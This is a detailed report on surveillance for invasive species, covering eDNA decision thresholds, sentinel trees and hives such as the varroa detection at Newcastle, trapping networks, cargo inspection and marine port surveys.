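Structured decision making lets the people responsible have this argument in advance. They list what they want to protect and the actions open to them, predict what each action would lead to if the species is present and if it is not, and compare the results. Sepulveda, Dumoulin and colleagues did this in *When are environmental DNA early detections of invasive species actionable?* (2023) for an imaginary detection of an introduced water plant, *Najas minor*, in Sebago Lake, Maine. They made their predictions under different levels of uncertainty and compared the outcome with an earlier exercise on imaginary detections of invasive mussels in Jordanelle Reservoir, Utah.

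In the Sebago exercise, a detection did not justify new action, because the plant could invade only limited parts of the lake and existing management already kept the expected harm to an acceptable level. In the Jordanelle exercise, the mussels had a high potential to invade, and the analysis favoured containing them.

The same positive test can justify a response in one place but not in another. Let p be the chance that the species is present, C the cost of responding, and L the loss that a response would avert if the species is there. Responding is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If a response costs $1 million and would avert $10 million of losses, the threshold is 10%. After one positive at a busy port, the chance of presence might be 91%, well above the threshold. At a remote lake, it might be 8% after one positive, slightly too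 low to justify a response, so the obvious next step is to take a second round of samples.

If L is smaller than C, the threshold is above 100% and no positive can reach it, however accurate the test is. Sebago seems to have been close to this, so the exercise was most useful as a reason not to spend much on testing for that plant. The method's weak point is L, which depends on guesses about spread and damage. A team that overestimates the damage will conclude that nearly every detection justifies action.

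The rule also allows for only one response, but managers can usually choose from several. Inspecting boats as they leave a lake costs little and can stop the next day, so its threshold is much lower than the threshold for poisoning the lake.

### Signals that nobody acted on

Agencies sometimes act on too little evidence, but they also fail to act when they have enough, often because nobody with the power to respond has read the result. Researchers first recorded the polyphagous shot hole borer, a beetle that attacks many kinds of tree, in South Africa in 2012, when they identified it by DNA barcoding (matching a standard stretch of a specimen's DNA to a reference). According to Fernandez Winzer, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *From detection to action*, nobody acted until somebody observed the beetle in the field in 2017.

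The researchers then looked for other overlooked records. They compared 10,084 South African entries in a public DNA database with two lists: a watch list of 400 species, and a list of 218 agricultural pests that inspectors had caught at the border but that had not become established there. Four species from the lists appeared to be in the country already. The check needs no new samples, but it works only if someone keeps the lists up to date and repeats the comparison regularly.

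Hawke's Bay in New Zealand has had one success and one failure with eDNA surveillance. The regional council first used it in 2022, found alligator weed and immediately began an eradication response. In June 2024, the council announced the region's first record of Senegal tea, an aggressive South American water plant, and said eDNA had first detected it (Hawke's Bay Regional Council, 2024). Collins Consulting's *Building an Effective eDNA Biosecurity Dashboard* (2025), the report of a workshop that council staff attended, adds that nobody noticed the data for two years. By then the plant had established a population. Waikato Regional Council's *Tracking Senegal tea* ranks the Hawke's Bay infestation as the country's largest, ahead of a 7-kilometre infestation in Waikato, the second largest.

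The council has since helped to test an alert system that compares new eDNA results with a watch list of 1,004 species and sends a report each month. Wilkinson, in *ReDNAAS*, credits the system with revealing several previously unknown incursions, which the council then managed, but does not name the species or say how the responses ended. There are still few well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which DNA gave the first signal. The best-known recent use is a trial, which Bioeconomy Science Institute (2026) announced in August, to find the nests of yellow-legged hornets in Auckland. Officials already knew about that incursion.

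The fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize and many other crops, may be another missed signal, but the evidence is thin. In Science Media Centre's *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets*, the geneticist Angela McGaughran calls the moth a missed opportunity for early detection and eradication in New Zealand, and says scientists picked it up retrospectively in eDNA-derived data. She doesn't say when or where the samples were collected. If surveyors collected them after the moth was already known, they show only that eDNA can detect it.

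Even an early sample might not have helped much. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fall armyworm* says the moth probably arrived on the wind from Australia around February 2022, and Vaughan, McGaughran and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Genetic Underpinnings of Ongoing Fall Armyworm (FAW) Range Expansion*, date the first detection to the same month. A sample could therefore have given a few weeks' warning at most, and some laboratories take about that long to return a result. Vaughan and colleagues also found preliminary signs of more than one introduction, and a pest that can blow in again is a poor candidate for eradication. The case supports checking stored data more than it supports the claim that DNA would have stopped the moth.

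### A flag for species known only from DNA

Some DNA detections go unused because official databases have no category for them. Current rules generally require somebody to confirm a species from its physical form, so databases either leave out a species known only from its DNA or list it as "uncertain", alongside doubtful identifications and old mistakes. In *Invisible invaders* (2026), Guy-Haim, Christoforou and colleagues proposed that databases label such records "molecularly detected alien species".

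A record would qualify for the flag if the species is clearly not native to the region, the evidence is molecular, and nobody has confirmed the species there by sight or specimen. Each entry would have to give the sampling date and place, collection method, marker, sequence quality, match confidence and reference database. The flag would come off once somebody found a specimen, and database managers could revise it if later surveys contradicted the detection.

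Flagged DNA records might provide early warning of a new species. In one example from Guy-Haim and colleagues, researchers found DNA from the larvae of a Red Sea snail in eastern Mediterranean plankton in 2018, a year before anyone saw an adult on the shore. Neighbouring countries could also use flagged records to decide what to look for next.

The proposal postpones the hardest part, which is setting error rates and a minimum standard of evidence for each marker. It recommends repeat detections but does not require them. A database that accepted every match from a single sample would soon fill with entries like the pathogen in the New Zealand thesis. The proposal also does not make anyone responsible for following up a flag, which is what went wrong with Senegal tea.

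### A sequence to agree before sampling

Sepulveda and colleagues recommend that managers and researchers sign a plan before sampling begins. It should define what counts as a positive, set out how much risk the managers will tolerate in each water body, and list the actions that would follow. Their decision tree gives more weight to positives that recur over time, and calls for faster action where a wrong decision to wait would do more harm. Combined with the checks above, the tree could run as follows.

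1. For each species and site, the managers estimate what each response would cost and what loss it would avert. If even a certain detection would change nothing, they drop that species from the targeted tests.
2. The managers and the laboratory agree how many samples and replicates must react before they call a result positive. They also agree who keeps the spare samples, and how to document each handover in case the result ends up in court.
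3. The agency names the person who will read every result, sets a deadline in days, and decides who will tell landowners, neighbouring agencies and the public.
4. After a first positive, the laboratory checks its blanks, sequences the copies and tests a second marker. Meanwhile, the agency starts any cheap measure that it can easily reverse, such as inspecting boats.
5. Surveyors resample at once, in and around the site and near any outfall or berth, and again a month or more later. If the species spreads quickly and the possible loss is large, the agency doesn't wait for the later round before it escalates.
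6. Crews search for the organism with a method whose sensitivity they have estimated beforehand. If they find it, delimitation starts that day. If they don't, the managers lower the probability by the amount the search justifies.
7. On a date fixed in the plan, a named official compares the probability with the threshold for each response and decides whether to act, keep sampling or close the case. The laboratory keeps the data, and somebody checks them again whenever the watch list changes.

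## Using sentinel trees and animals

A find on a sentinel plant or animal usually comes with a specimen, which avoids most arguments over what a positive DNA test proves.

Sentinel trees serve two purposes. Some are a country's own tree species growing abroad, where researchers watch which local insects and diseases attack them before those pests spread. Others grow near ports and freight depots at home, where finding a new pest on one shows that the pest has arrived. Trees abroad cannot provide a first detection at home, but researchers can use them to add species to watch lists, which omit most of the species that arrive.

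### European trees planted in China

The emerald ash borer shows how planting trees on another continent can help identify future pests. In China, the beetle lives mainly on dead or severely stressed native ashes, but it attacks living North American ashes planted there (Raffa, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2023, *Approaches to Forecasting Damage by Invasive Forest Insects and Pathogens*). Regularly inspecting those trees might have revealed the danger before the beetle reached Detroit.

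Roques, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Planting Sentinel European Trees in Eastern Asia as a Novel Method*, tested the idea with 1,100 seedlings from French nurseries, each 1 to 1.5 metres tall. In May 2007 they planted 100 each of cork oak, holm oak, silver fir and Italian cypress in a nursery district near Beijing. A year later they planted 100 each of seven species, the same four and sessile oak, beech and hornbeam, on a small farm surrounded by forest near Fuyang, about 1,200 km away. Chinese quarantine rules prohibited pines.

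Until 2011 the team visited from May to October, monthly at Beijing and every two weeks at Fuyang. They examined every seedling, photographed each new kind of damage, and beat the branches over a sheet to dislodge insects. They tried to rear some larvae to adulthood in gauze bags on the plant, and kept others for DNA analysis.

They collected 596 insects of 104 species, with 96 species at Fuyang and eight at Beijing. European inspectors had never intercepted most of these species, and nobody had considered them likely invaders. How many are new threats depends on the evidence required. The researchers counted 38, the species they saw on more than five seedlings in at least two different years. But many of the 38 were adult beetles and bugs that had come to feed, and an insect that eats oak leaves may be unable to breed on oak. Only six species completed their development on the seedlings.

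Some of the most damaging insects are unlikely to spread through trade. Two kinds of white grub, for example, can kill seedlings by eating their roots, but most plants are traded without soil. Roques and colleagues were more worried about a bagworm moth and a slug sawfly, which strip leaves and may spend the winter as inconspicuous eggs on twigs. In preliminary quarantine tests in France, the bagworm developed easily on most European broadleaved trees. Five years' work identified only two strong candidates, but advance warning of one seriously damaging species could justify the effort.

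Most of the trees died, probably from lack of water and cold rather than insects, and by November 2010 only 185 (17%) were left. The Fuyang seedlings had spent several weeks in quarantine without being watered. The researchers concluded that three years is long enough for such an experiment, because the number of species at Fuyang rose steadily for three years and levelled off in 2011. The losses weaken that conclusion, because by then no more than 86 of the 700 trees there were alive to attract new species.

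The insects were also hard to identify. The team identified 27 of the 104 to species and another 25 to genus. Morales-Rodríguez, Anslan and colleagues (2019), in *Forewarned is forearmed*, explain that authorities normally carry out a formal risk analysis only for a pest that scientists have described, so an unnamed caterpillar is unlikely to lead to any regulation. Vettraino, Roques and colleagues (2015), in *Sentinel Trees as a Tool to Forecast Invasions of Alien Plant Pathogens*, studied fungi on the oaks at Fuyang but could not confirm that the fungi they detected were Asian, because nobody had tested the planting stock for fungi beforehand.

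### Nurseries, botanic gardens and the HOMED network

In a sentinel nursery, researchers instead grow an exporting country's own plants in that country, without pesticides, to see which pests might travel with them. Kenis, Li and colleagues did this for two years at two sites in China, with five plants that Europe imports (*Sentinel nurseries to assess the phytosanitary risks from insect pests*, 2018). By Raffa and colleagues' count, only 32% of the 220 pairings of insect and plant were already known. Published pest lists, which risk assessors usually rely on, therefore omit much of what lives on traded plants. *The sentinel tree nursery as an early warning system* cautions that a nursery does not show how much damage those insects would do after arrival.

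Botanic gardens already have mature foreign trees. HOMED, an EU-funded research project, combined them with new plantings in France, Italy, Switzerland, China and South Africa between 2019 and 2022, and also drew on an earlier aphid survey in New Zealand. The project covered 122 kinds of woody plant. Its standard planting had 50 plants of each species, in blocks of 25, which the teams inspected monthly during the growing season. *Towards a global sentinel plants research strategy* (Migliorini, Auger-Rozenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mature trees cost the project almost nothing and greatly increased detections of wood borers and bark beetles, which seldom develop in young trees. The researchers call the approach validated, but when they wrote, the teams were still analysing their collections and had no total of new threats.

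Gardens have weaknesses too. They usually hold only a few trees of each species, and gardeners remove dying trees, which may be the best evidence of a new pest. Gardens can also let pests in. Migliorini and colleagues list the chestnut blight fungus, which devastated American chestnuts, among the invaders that first entered a country through a botanic garden.

### Why attack abroad does not predict damage at home

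Tests on young trees can raise a false alarm. After the pinewood nematode killed large numbers of mature pines in Japan, experiments suggested that seedlings of many North American trees were highly susceptible too. The nematode turned out to be native to North America, where mature pines tolerate it. Raffa and colleagues cite this case as a warning against using seedlings to predict how forests will respond. Tests on seedlings can also miss a threat. Roques and colleagues found no wood borers and say their method is unsuitable for detecting them.

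Damage in a sentinel planting can also understate what would happen elsewhere, because the insect's predators and parasites are present and it may become far more numerous without them. Raffa and colleagues think this matters more for leaf-eaters and sap-suckers than for wood borers, which makes it a particular concern for the Chinese experiment, where 100 of the 104 species fed on leaves. Sentinel plantings also cannot identify a beetle that becomes dangerous only after it picks up a new fungus in the invaded country.

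About 86% of the non-native forest insects established in the United States have no reports of damage there. If the same proportion held for the 38 insects from China, about five would do noticeable damage in Europe, but the experiment could not show which five. The experiment also covered only two sites, and no species appeared at both, so a third site would probably have added many more species.

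The results are better suited to watch lists and reference collections than to import bans. If an insect has been named and its DNA sequence is on file, a European laboratory could recognise it in days, whereas identifying the ash borer in Michigan took more than a year.

### Urban trees near Australian ports

New forest pests tend to appear first in cities, where imported goods arrive. *Sentinel trees for early detection of non-native forest pests and pathogens* (Carnegie, Summerell and colleagues, 2026) reports that observations on urban trees produced most of Australia's new detections over the past 30 years. This is a good reason to inspect city trees, but weaker evidence that scheduled inspections work, because most of the country's finds come from general surveillance.

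Surveyors began checking Melbourne's elms for Dutch elm disease in 1998. Programmes for a wider range of pests followed in Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane, and most state capitals now take part in a national scheme, Forest Watch Australia. Planners choose the area before the trees. Victoria's programme used the locations of import facilities and local councils' tree databases, as Carnegie and colleagues describe. Plant Health Australia (2024), which coordinates the national scheme, reports mapping the 30 areas in each state where pests are most likely to enter. Inspectors look within such areas for parks and other green spaces with many trees that the target pests could attack.

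Inspectors made 7,191 visual assessments in 2024–25, according to Plant Health Australia's *Forest Watch Australia Program Summary 2024-25* (2025). Its *A tree-mendous year for Forest Watch Australia* reports that they found no exotic forest pests. If the trees were a random sample and inspectors never missed an infested one, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, an infestation rate above about one tree in 2,400. If they noticed only one infested tree in five, the limit would be about one in 480. A pest that had just arrived on a handful of trees could be well below either limit. The programme's summary does not give the interval between visits to the same tree, so it is hard to judge how long such a pest might go unseen.

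Earlier surveys of high-risk sites in Australia also found few new pests, although Carnegie and colleagues note that the states had not used these surveys consistently. New Zealand has inspected trees around its ports since the late 1980s, and its site inspections still find organisms new to the country. So the method can find new arrivals, and some of the difference between the two countries' results probably comes from how long and how steadily each has searched.

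The forest industry proposed to pay for most of the national scheme by raising its biosecurity levy by AU$0.045 per cubic metre of timber. The cost of inspecting each tree can't be calculated from this figure because the money also covers traps and training. The failed attempt to eradicate giant pine scale cost the industry more than AU$2.2 million, about what the increase would raise on 49 million cubic metres of timber. Carnegie and colleagues attribute the failure partly to late detection.

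### Trap trees

An ordinary sentinel tree is useful only if the pest chooses it. Workers make trap trees more attractive to pests by girdling them (cutting away a ring of bark), wounding the trunk or adding a chemical lure. A weakened tree gives off scents that draw beetles looking for somewhere to lay eggs.

Trap trees are especially useful for the emerald ash borer because no lure attracts it from a long distance. Crews girdle an ash in spring, leave it standing through the summer, then fell it and peel off the bark to look for larvae. They can find an infestation this way years before exit holes or a thinning crown would reveal it.

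Crews must kill a tree and spend many hours peeling it to get one season's information about one place. If they do not return before the next spring, the tree becomes a source of new beetles. Foresters therefore use trap trees mainly to follow a pest already known to be in the region. Few councils would kill street trees every year to look for a pest that is probably absent. Raffa and colleagues note that urban stress can make trees more prone to attack, so city trees may partly serve the same purpose without girdling.

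### Varroa mites in the Newcastle hives

*Varroa destructor* is a mite the size of a sesame seed that feeds on honeybees and can infect them with viruses. Until 2022, Australia was the only major honey-producing country without it. The country keeps sentinel beehives at several ports, and biosecurity officers inspect them every six weeks, according to CSIRO, the national science agency. Sticky mats inside the hives catch mites that fall from the bees.

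On 22 June 2022, officers found the varroa mite in two of the six sentinel hives around the port of Newcastle, in New South Wales. The fullest account of the early response is *First detection and initial distribution of Varroa destructor in New South Wales* (Bourke, Page and colleagues, 2024), written by staff of the state agency that ran the response. According to the paper, the national surveillance programme paid for sentinel hives at only one port in the state after 2021, Port Botany, and the state agency kept the Newcastle hives going itself. Without the Newcastle hives, the mite would probably have gone unnoticed for many more months, and beekeepers would by then have taken infested hives to almond and blueberry orchards, which together need more than 215,000 hives.

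Officers killed all six colonies that evening. Four days later the state banned the movement of hives, and crews then began killing every colony, managed or wild, within 10 km of each infested site. Officials knew of two infested premises on the first day, nine on day 6, 38 on day 20 and 100 on day 100. The state agency, NSW DPI (2022), attributed new finds in August to its tracing and surveillance.

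Early in the response, CSIRO reported that nobody knew how or when the mite had arrived. Tracing did not supply a date, but it indicated that the mite had probably been spreading for months. Most of the 38 infested premises that officers had found by day 20 almost certainly had mites before the ban on moving hives, and on day 33 officers found another infested site near Coffs Harbour, hundreds of kilometres up the coast. Inspecting sentinel hives every six weeks does not guarantee detection within six weeks of arrival, because infested bees first have to reach one of those hives, and six hives are a tiny sample of a district's bees.

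The warning still came early by international standards, and early enough for Australia to attempt eradication. When officials in New Zealand found the mite in Auckland in April 2000, it had probably been in the country for three to five years, and within three months they judged that eradication was unlikely to succeed.

Australia gave up trying to eradicate the mites in September 2023, after spending A$101 million. The Australian Department of Agriculture cites technical, operational, legal, economic, environmental and social factors, without ranking them. The first 100 days suggest some of the practical difficulties. Each isolated infested site added about 314 km² in which crews had to find every colony, including wild ones that no beekeeper had registered. Before the ban on moving hives, beekeepers had taken some from Newcastle to Trangie, about 450 km from the eradication zone, although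 inspectors found no mites in them. From August the state let beekeepers in low-risk areas move hives again if they followed certain rules, including washing a sample of bees in alcohol to check for mites, a kind of test that misses some light infestations.

The attempt was a reasonable gamble even though no country had ever eradicated the mite. Forecasters expected the mite to cost more than A$70 million a year if it became established, so success would have repaid the A$101 million in about 17 months. Sentinel hives have also helped detect a related mite, *Varroa jacobsoni*. One at the Port of Brisbane yielded a single specimen in February 2024, and the Australian Department of Agriculture reports that authorities have eradicated this species each time it has appeared in Queensland.

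### Setting up a sentinel site

The Australian programmes and the plantings abroad suggest the following procedure for a site at home.

1. Use import records to find where risky goods are unpacked, which may be a warehouse far from the dock, and look for host trees or a place for hives nearby.
2. Choose several kinds of tree and several ages. Young trees suit leaf-eating insects, while wood borers need mature ones. Give each tree a number and map it.
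3. Ask the landowner or council to give notice before anyone fells, prunes or sprays the trees. For hives, agree who will replace a colony that dies.
4. Record the insects, diseases and old damage already present, with photographs, so that inspectors can recognise a change. Test any new planting stock before it goes into the ground.
5. Set the interval between visits by how fast the pest becomes visible and how fast it spreads. Monthly visits in the growing season suit leaf-eaters. For the ash borer, whose symptoms take about four years to appear, more frequent visits add little, and the money is better spent on peeling bark.
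6. Arrange in advance who will identify specimens and how quickly, and who will rear larvae that nobody can name.
7. Record every visit, including those that find nothing, with the date, the inspector and the trees examined.
8. Measure the inspectors' sensitivity. A supervisor can put imitation exit holes or egg masses on 20 trees and count how many the inspectors report.

A sentinel site can stop working without anyone noticing, because a failed site and a pest-free one both produce negative reports. Dead or missing trees are the plainest sign. Others need a deliberate check:

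- Inspectors stop recording even common local insects. They may have stopped looking closely, or somebody may be spraying nearby. Roques and colleagues suspected that pest control in neighbouring nurseries explained why they found only eight species near Beijing.
- A hive's mats are missing or out of date, or a beekeeper has treated the colony against mites.
- Somebody else finds a new pest close to the site, and it turns out to have been there through several inspections.
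- Importers have moved to another terminal or warehouse district, but the sentinels have stayed where they were.
- Specimens wait for months in a laboratory freezer.
- The funding agreement has ended and no agency has taken over the visits.

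## Setting traps and inspecting around ports

A trap, like a sentinel tree or hive, usually supplies a specimen, and inspectors can leave it unattended for weeks. The lure mainly determines what it catches. Moth traps usually contain a synthetic copy of the sex pheromone that females release to attract mates. Males may follow it from far away. Few other species respond, so an inspector can check a trap quickly. Fruit fly surveys often use chemicals that attract males for other reasons, such as methyl eugenol, which many plants produce. Food baits, which smell of ammonia and decaying protein, also attract females, but usually only from nearby.

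Traps for wood-boring beetles often use the odours of host trees. Ethanol smells like a dying tree and alpha-pinene like conifer resin, and each attracts many species. The usual trap is a stack of black funnels that resembles a trunk. Beetles that fly into it drop through the funnels into a cup of preservative.

### Lure strength and trap spacing

An insect's chance of capture falls with its distance from the trap. A common formula for this chance is 2/(e^(d/L) + e^(−d/L)), where d is the distance and L is the distance at which the chance is 65%. If L is 5 metres, an insect 10 metres away has a 27% chance of capture, and one 25 metres away has about a 1% chance. If L is 20 metres, the chance at 25 metres is 53%. Halving L cuts the area each trap covers to a quarter, so a network whose lure reaches half as far needs four times as many traps for the same sensitivity.

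To measure capture rates, researchers mark insects with dye, release them at known distances from the traps and count how many they recapture. Shelly, Nishimoto and colleagues (2010), in *Capture Probability of Released Males of Two Bactrocera Species*, did this in a working California network of about 25,000 traps across 6,400 km² of the Los Angeles area. The traps were for *Bactrocera*, a genus of fruit flies that attack many crops. The researchers released marked males of the oriental fruit fly, which responds to methyl eugenol, and of the melon fly, which responds to a weaker lure, cue-lure.

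They estimated that five methyl eugenol traps per square mile would detect an oriental fruit fly population with about 50 males more than 99.9% of the time. Detection of melon flies would not be this certain until there were about 350 males. On an even grid, five traps per square mile are about 720 metres apart, and no fly is more than about 510 metres from a trap.

These estimates imply that a male oriental fruit fly has roughly a 13% chance of being caught and a male melon fly roughly 2%. The table uses those rates to show how many males must be present for a given chance of catching at least one.

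| Chance of catching at least one male | Oriental fruit fly | Melon fly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 males | 35 males |
| 95% | 22 males | 150 males |
| 99.9% | 50 males | 350 males |

The table overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that each male's chance of capture is independent of the others'. A new population often starts from a few infested fruits, so its flies emerge close together and may all be far from a trap. Suppose each male has a 24% chance of capture in half of the possible starting places and a 2% chance in the other half. The average is still 13%, but the network would detect a population of 50 males only about 82% of the time. Laboratory-reared flies may also respond to lures differently from wild ones.

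At the prices in the Mexican fruit fly survey that Stutts and colleagues costed, a trap costs about $40 for 60 days, or $245 a year. As a rough guide, the 12,500 or so methyl eugenol traps would then cost about $3 million a year, and the whole network about $6 million. Halving the number of methyl eugenol traps would save about $1.5 million a year, but the population at which detection is nearly certain would roughly double, to 100 males. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how fast the flies breed. *Establishing criteria for the management of tephritid fruit fly outbreaks* illustrates how a sparser grid may let one or more generations pass before detection.

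After a catch, agencies usually set more traps around it to find the edge of the infestation. Caton, Manoukis and Pallipparambil simulated two standard American trapping grids, one of 8 km for the leek moth and one of 14.5 km for the Mediterranean fruit fly. The average probability of capture was 86% for the moth and 71% for the fly, far above the 23% that Stutts and colleagues found for the Mexican fruit fly. Traps in the core of each grid accounted for at least 86% of that probability, and the simulations indicated that both grids were larger than necessary.

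### General traps for wood-boring beetles

The Los Angeles network targets a single genus. Haack and Rabaglia (2013) estimate that there are about 6,000 species of bark and ambrosia beetles worldwide, too many to give each its own grid of traps. In the Australian count of forest pests, pest-specific traps made none of the first detections. The alternative is to set a few traps with general lures at each of many high-risk sites and identify everything they catch.

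*Early Detection and Rapid Response for Non-Native Bark and Ambrosia Beetles* (Rabaglia, Duerr and colleagues, 2008) describes a pilot project that the US Forest Service ran from 2001 to 2005. The project set three or four traps at each of 310 sites in 22 states. The sites were near ports at first, and later also near landfills, warehouses and wood recyclers, where packing wood ends up. The traps used three lures, which were ethanol, ethanol with alpha-pinene, and a blend of bark beetle pheromones. A fourth lure had to come from Germany and attracted only one of the target species, so the team dropped it in 2003.

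Taxonomists identified more than 250,000 specimens and found five species new to North America:

- *Hylurgops palliatus*, near Erie, Pennsylvania, in 2001
- *Xyleborus similis* in Houston and *Xyleborus glabratus* near Savannah, Georgia, in 2002
- *Scolytus schevyrewi* in Colorado and Utah in 2003
- *Xyleborus seriatus* in Massachusetts in 2005

The traps also produced 19 new state records of foreign beetles already known elsewhere in the country.

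None of the five finds led to an eradication attempt. Rabaglia and colleagues explain that follow-up surveys found each species across several counties or states, too widely spread for a practical response. This doesn't fit their own account of *X. glabratus* well, because the follow-up survey around Savannah in 2002 caught no more of the beetles. They add that officials would probably have responded to a potentially devastating species if the traps had caught it earlier. *X. glabratus* turned out to be the most dangerous of the five, but nobody recognised this in time. It carries the fungus that causes laurel wilt, which has since killed redbay trees across much of the south-eastern United States.

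One aim of the pilot was to determine what a national programme would cost, but the report gives no spending total. The project ran nearly 1,000 traps for a season each, or about 200 for every new species. The New Zealand port model described earlier implies a price of about $350 per trap per year, which would put the cost of the trapping at about $350,000, or $70,000 per new species. The true figure may well be higher, because identifying every beetle added significantly to the cost, according to Rabaglia and colleagues.

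The national programme began in 2007. *Bark and Ambrosia Beetles Show Different Invasion Patterns in the USA* reports that it samples 10 to 15 states a year, with 7 to 10 sites in each. According to *Invasive Forest Pests*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, the plan was to cover a third of the states each year. A beetle that arrives just after the crews leave can therefore breed for about two years before they return. The choice of lure leaves another gap. *Responses of Native and Non-native Bark and Ambrosia Beetles* (Hartshorn, Coyle and Rabaglia, 2021) analysed the programme's catches and concluded that ethanol suits general trapping, but some foreign species need their own lures.

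### How many general traps a site needs

Three traps per site is probably too few. For *Integrating landscape ecology into generic surveillance plans for bark- and wood-boring beetles*, Nardi, Rassati and colleagues set 16 traps in an area of about 4 km² at each of 13 sites in Europe and North America. Most sites were near ports, airports, railway stations or warehouses. Between May and September 2019, the traps caught more than 61,000 beetles of 299 species, including 21 species not native to the continent where they were caught.

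The researchers used the number of rarely caught species to estimate how many the traps had missed. On average, 16 traps caught 71% of the estimated total, with a range of 34% to 92% between sites. When the researchers removed eight traps at random from the data, they lost 22.5% of the species caught. With only four traps left, they lost 41.5%. The losses were greatest in built-up areas, where foreign beetles tend to appear first. For an area of 4 km², Nardi and colleagues recommend at least eight traps where forest dominates and 16 in a city. Traps near trees caught more beetles than those among roads and buildings, so a small patch of woodland near a dock is a better place for a trap than the dock.

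These percentages describe how much of an existing beetle community the traps sampled. The chance of catching a species that arrived last month would be much lower. This is partly why Tauranga needed 175 times as many traps per square kilometre in Nguyen and colleagues' model as Nardi and colleagues recommend for cities.

### Camera traps and image recognition

In the American pilot, the work of identifying specimens limited the number of traps more than funding for traps did. Three taxonomists handled all the samples and spent over half their time sorting and counting common species. From 2005, state staff and graduate students took a course in recognising the most common beetles and removed them before the taxonomists examined the samples.

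Software could do some of this sorting. A camera trap photographs its catch and transmits the pictures, a program compares them with images of known species, and a specialist checks any it flags. This is not yet routine for general beetle trapping. In 2026, Nardi and colleagues still listed automated traps and faster, more accurate identification with AI among the needs of plant health agencies. The European Union is funding a project called FORSAID to develop such tools for forests.

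The pilot's catch shows what error rates would be acceptable. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 250,000 ordinary beetles, specialists would have to check about 2,500 false alarms to find five new species, but it would spare them from checking the other 99%. Missed beetles matter more. If the program wrongly labelled 10% of the unfamiliar beetles as common species, a new arrival caught only once would have a one in ten chance of never being seen by a specialist.

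The rate of misses is also harder to measure. A program's training images may contain no examples of a species that nobody expected, so its accuracy on familiar pests is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. A fair test uses photographs of species the developers deliberately left out of the training set, taken in real traps with wet, broken and overlapping insects.

Automation is easier in a pheromone trap, where most of the insects belong to the target species or its relatives. The main gain there is speed. If inspectors empty a trap once a month, a catch waits about two weeks on average before anyone sees it, and a daily photograph would remove nearly all of that delay. Photographs would not make the lure stronger, so they would not help detect insects that never reach the trap.

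### Random inspections of cargo

Tobin says American border inspectors examine 2% of cargo. They favour shipments that look risky, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how much infested cargo is arriving. To estimate that, the US Department of Agriculture runs a separate programme of random inspections. According to *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022), each participating seaport picks two 40-foot containers at random every week for each type of cargo in its survey. Inspectors record clean shipments as well as infested ones, so dividing the number of infested shipments by the total gives an unbiased estimate of the detection rate.

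Between 2003 and 2020, inspectors found wood borers in 180 of 87,571 consignments with wood packaging, or 0.21%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. An estimate from a single year is much less precise. With some 6,000 inspections a year, inspectors would expect to find about 13 infested consignments, but could easily find 7 or 20 by chance alone.

The sample was large enough to test the effect of an international rule, adopted in 2002, that exporters must heat or fumigate packing wood. In 2003 and 2004, before the United States enforced the rule, the rate was 0.34%. It was 61% lower than that in 2005 and 2006, but only 36% lower between 2010 and 2020. Haack and colleagues found no significant fall for wood from China or for general packaging in sea containers. Treatment seems to have helped, but pests still arrive in packing wood.

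Even a low infestation rate means many infested loads. About 55 million 20-foot container units entered the country in 2020, 45% of them by sea, and an earlier survey found wood packaging in about three-quarters of containerised sea cargo. If every consignment filled one 40-foot container, a rate of 0.21% would mean nearly 20,000 infested consignments a year by sea alone. Many consignments fill several containers, which would lower the number, but inspectors miss larvae inside the wood, which would raise it. USDA (2021) reports that border officers intercept wood borers and bark beetles in packing wood about 300 times a year. On these rough figures, they catch 1–2% of infested loads.

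Opening more containers helps only in proportion to how well inspectors search them. The share of infested loads that gets through is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of loads inspected and the chance that inspectors find an infestation in a load they open. If they inspect 2% of loads at random and find half of the infestations in those loads, 99% of the infested loads get through. Inspecting 10%, as New Zealand does, would still let 95% through at the same detection rate. Choosing the riskiest shipments improves on this, but many infestations would still get past the port and have to be found by traps and surveys elsewhere.

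A beetle intercepted in a pallet at the dock shows that the species can travel, but not that it is living in the country, so an interception does not count as a first detection. Inspectors also identify most of these insects only to family, which is not specific enough to record a new species. Rabaglia and colleagues report that the beetles inspectors intercepted most often were also more likely to establish, so interceptions do help in choosing which species to trap. But several ambrosia beetles that inspectors had never intercepted also established in the United States. Haack and Rabaglia also caution that interception records need to be read with the inspection policies behind them in mind.

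### Surveys of marine ports

Marine species arrive in ballast water and on hulls, so inspectors can't find them by opening containers. New Zealand has surveyed its busiest ports and marinas since 2002 and now covers 12 of them every six months. *Marine High Risk Site Surveillance Programme* (Woods, Seaward and Inglis, 2016) describes how the surveys work. Divers search wharf piles, pontoons and moorings, and other staff walk the shore. Boats tow a sled along the seabed, and crews set baited box traps and shelters called crab condos to catch crabs. Planners use a grid of the harbour to choose most of the sampling sites beforehand, so that teams don't just pick places that are pleasant to dive.

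A standard port has 243 sampling locations, and Auckland has 486. A survey of 243 locations would have a 95% chance of finding a species that lived at 1.2% of them, if every search were perfect. But a sled is little use for finding an animal on a wharf pile. The original plan for Bluff Harbour included 80 crab trap locations, 100 sled tows and 30 dives. A crab that only those traps can catch would have to live at about 3.7% of the trap locations for the survey to have the same 95% chance of finding it, and at more of them if the traps sometimes miss crabs.

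Boating NZ's *Synergy protects our seas* (2026), which reprints an article from the biosecurity ministry's journal, reports that the first 42 rounds of surveys found 24 species new to New Zealand and 268 cases in which a foreign species had spread to a new place. This record is stronger than that of most official searches described so far. It depends on a national identification service that combines taxonomists with DNA tests. Staff send the service anything that looks out of place, whether or not it is on the target list.

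None of the programme's five main targets, which include the European shore crab and the northern Pacific sea star, is known to live in New Zealand, so none of the 24 new species is on the current list of main targets. The 2015–16 surveys found none of the five, but they found all four secondary targets, which were already established in the country. One of these, the Mediterranean fanworm, was a main target until 2011. Counting new species does not show how early the surveys found them or how many other species they missed.

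Australia designed a similar system for 18 ports, but states applied it at only five. McDonald, Wellington and colleagues (2020) report in *A united front against marine invaders* that a single port survey often cost more than AU$350,000. The plan called for a survey only every two years, which left enough time for a pest to establish between surveys. In some Western Australian ports, crocodiles and safety zones around terminals kept staff out of the water.

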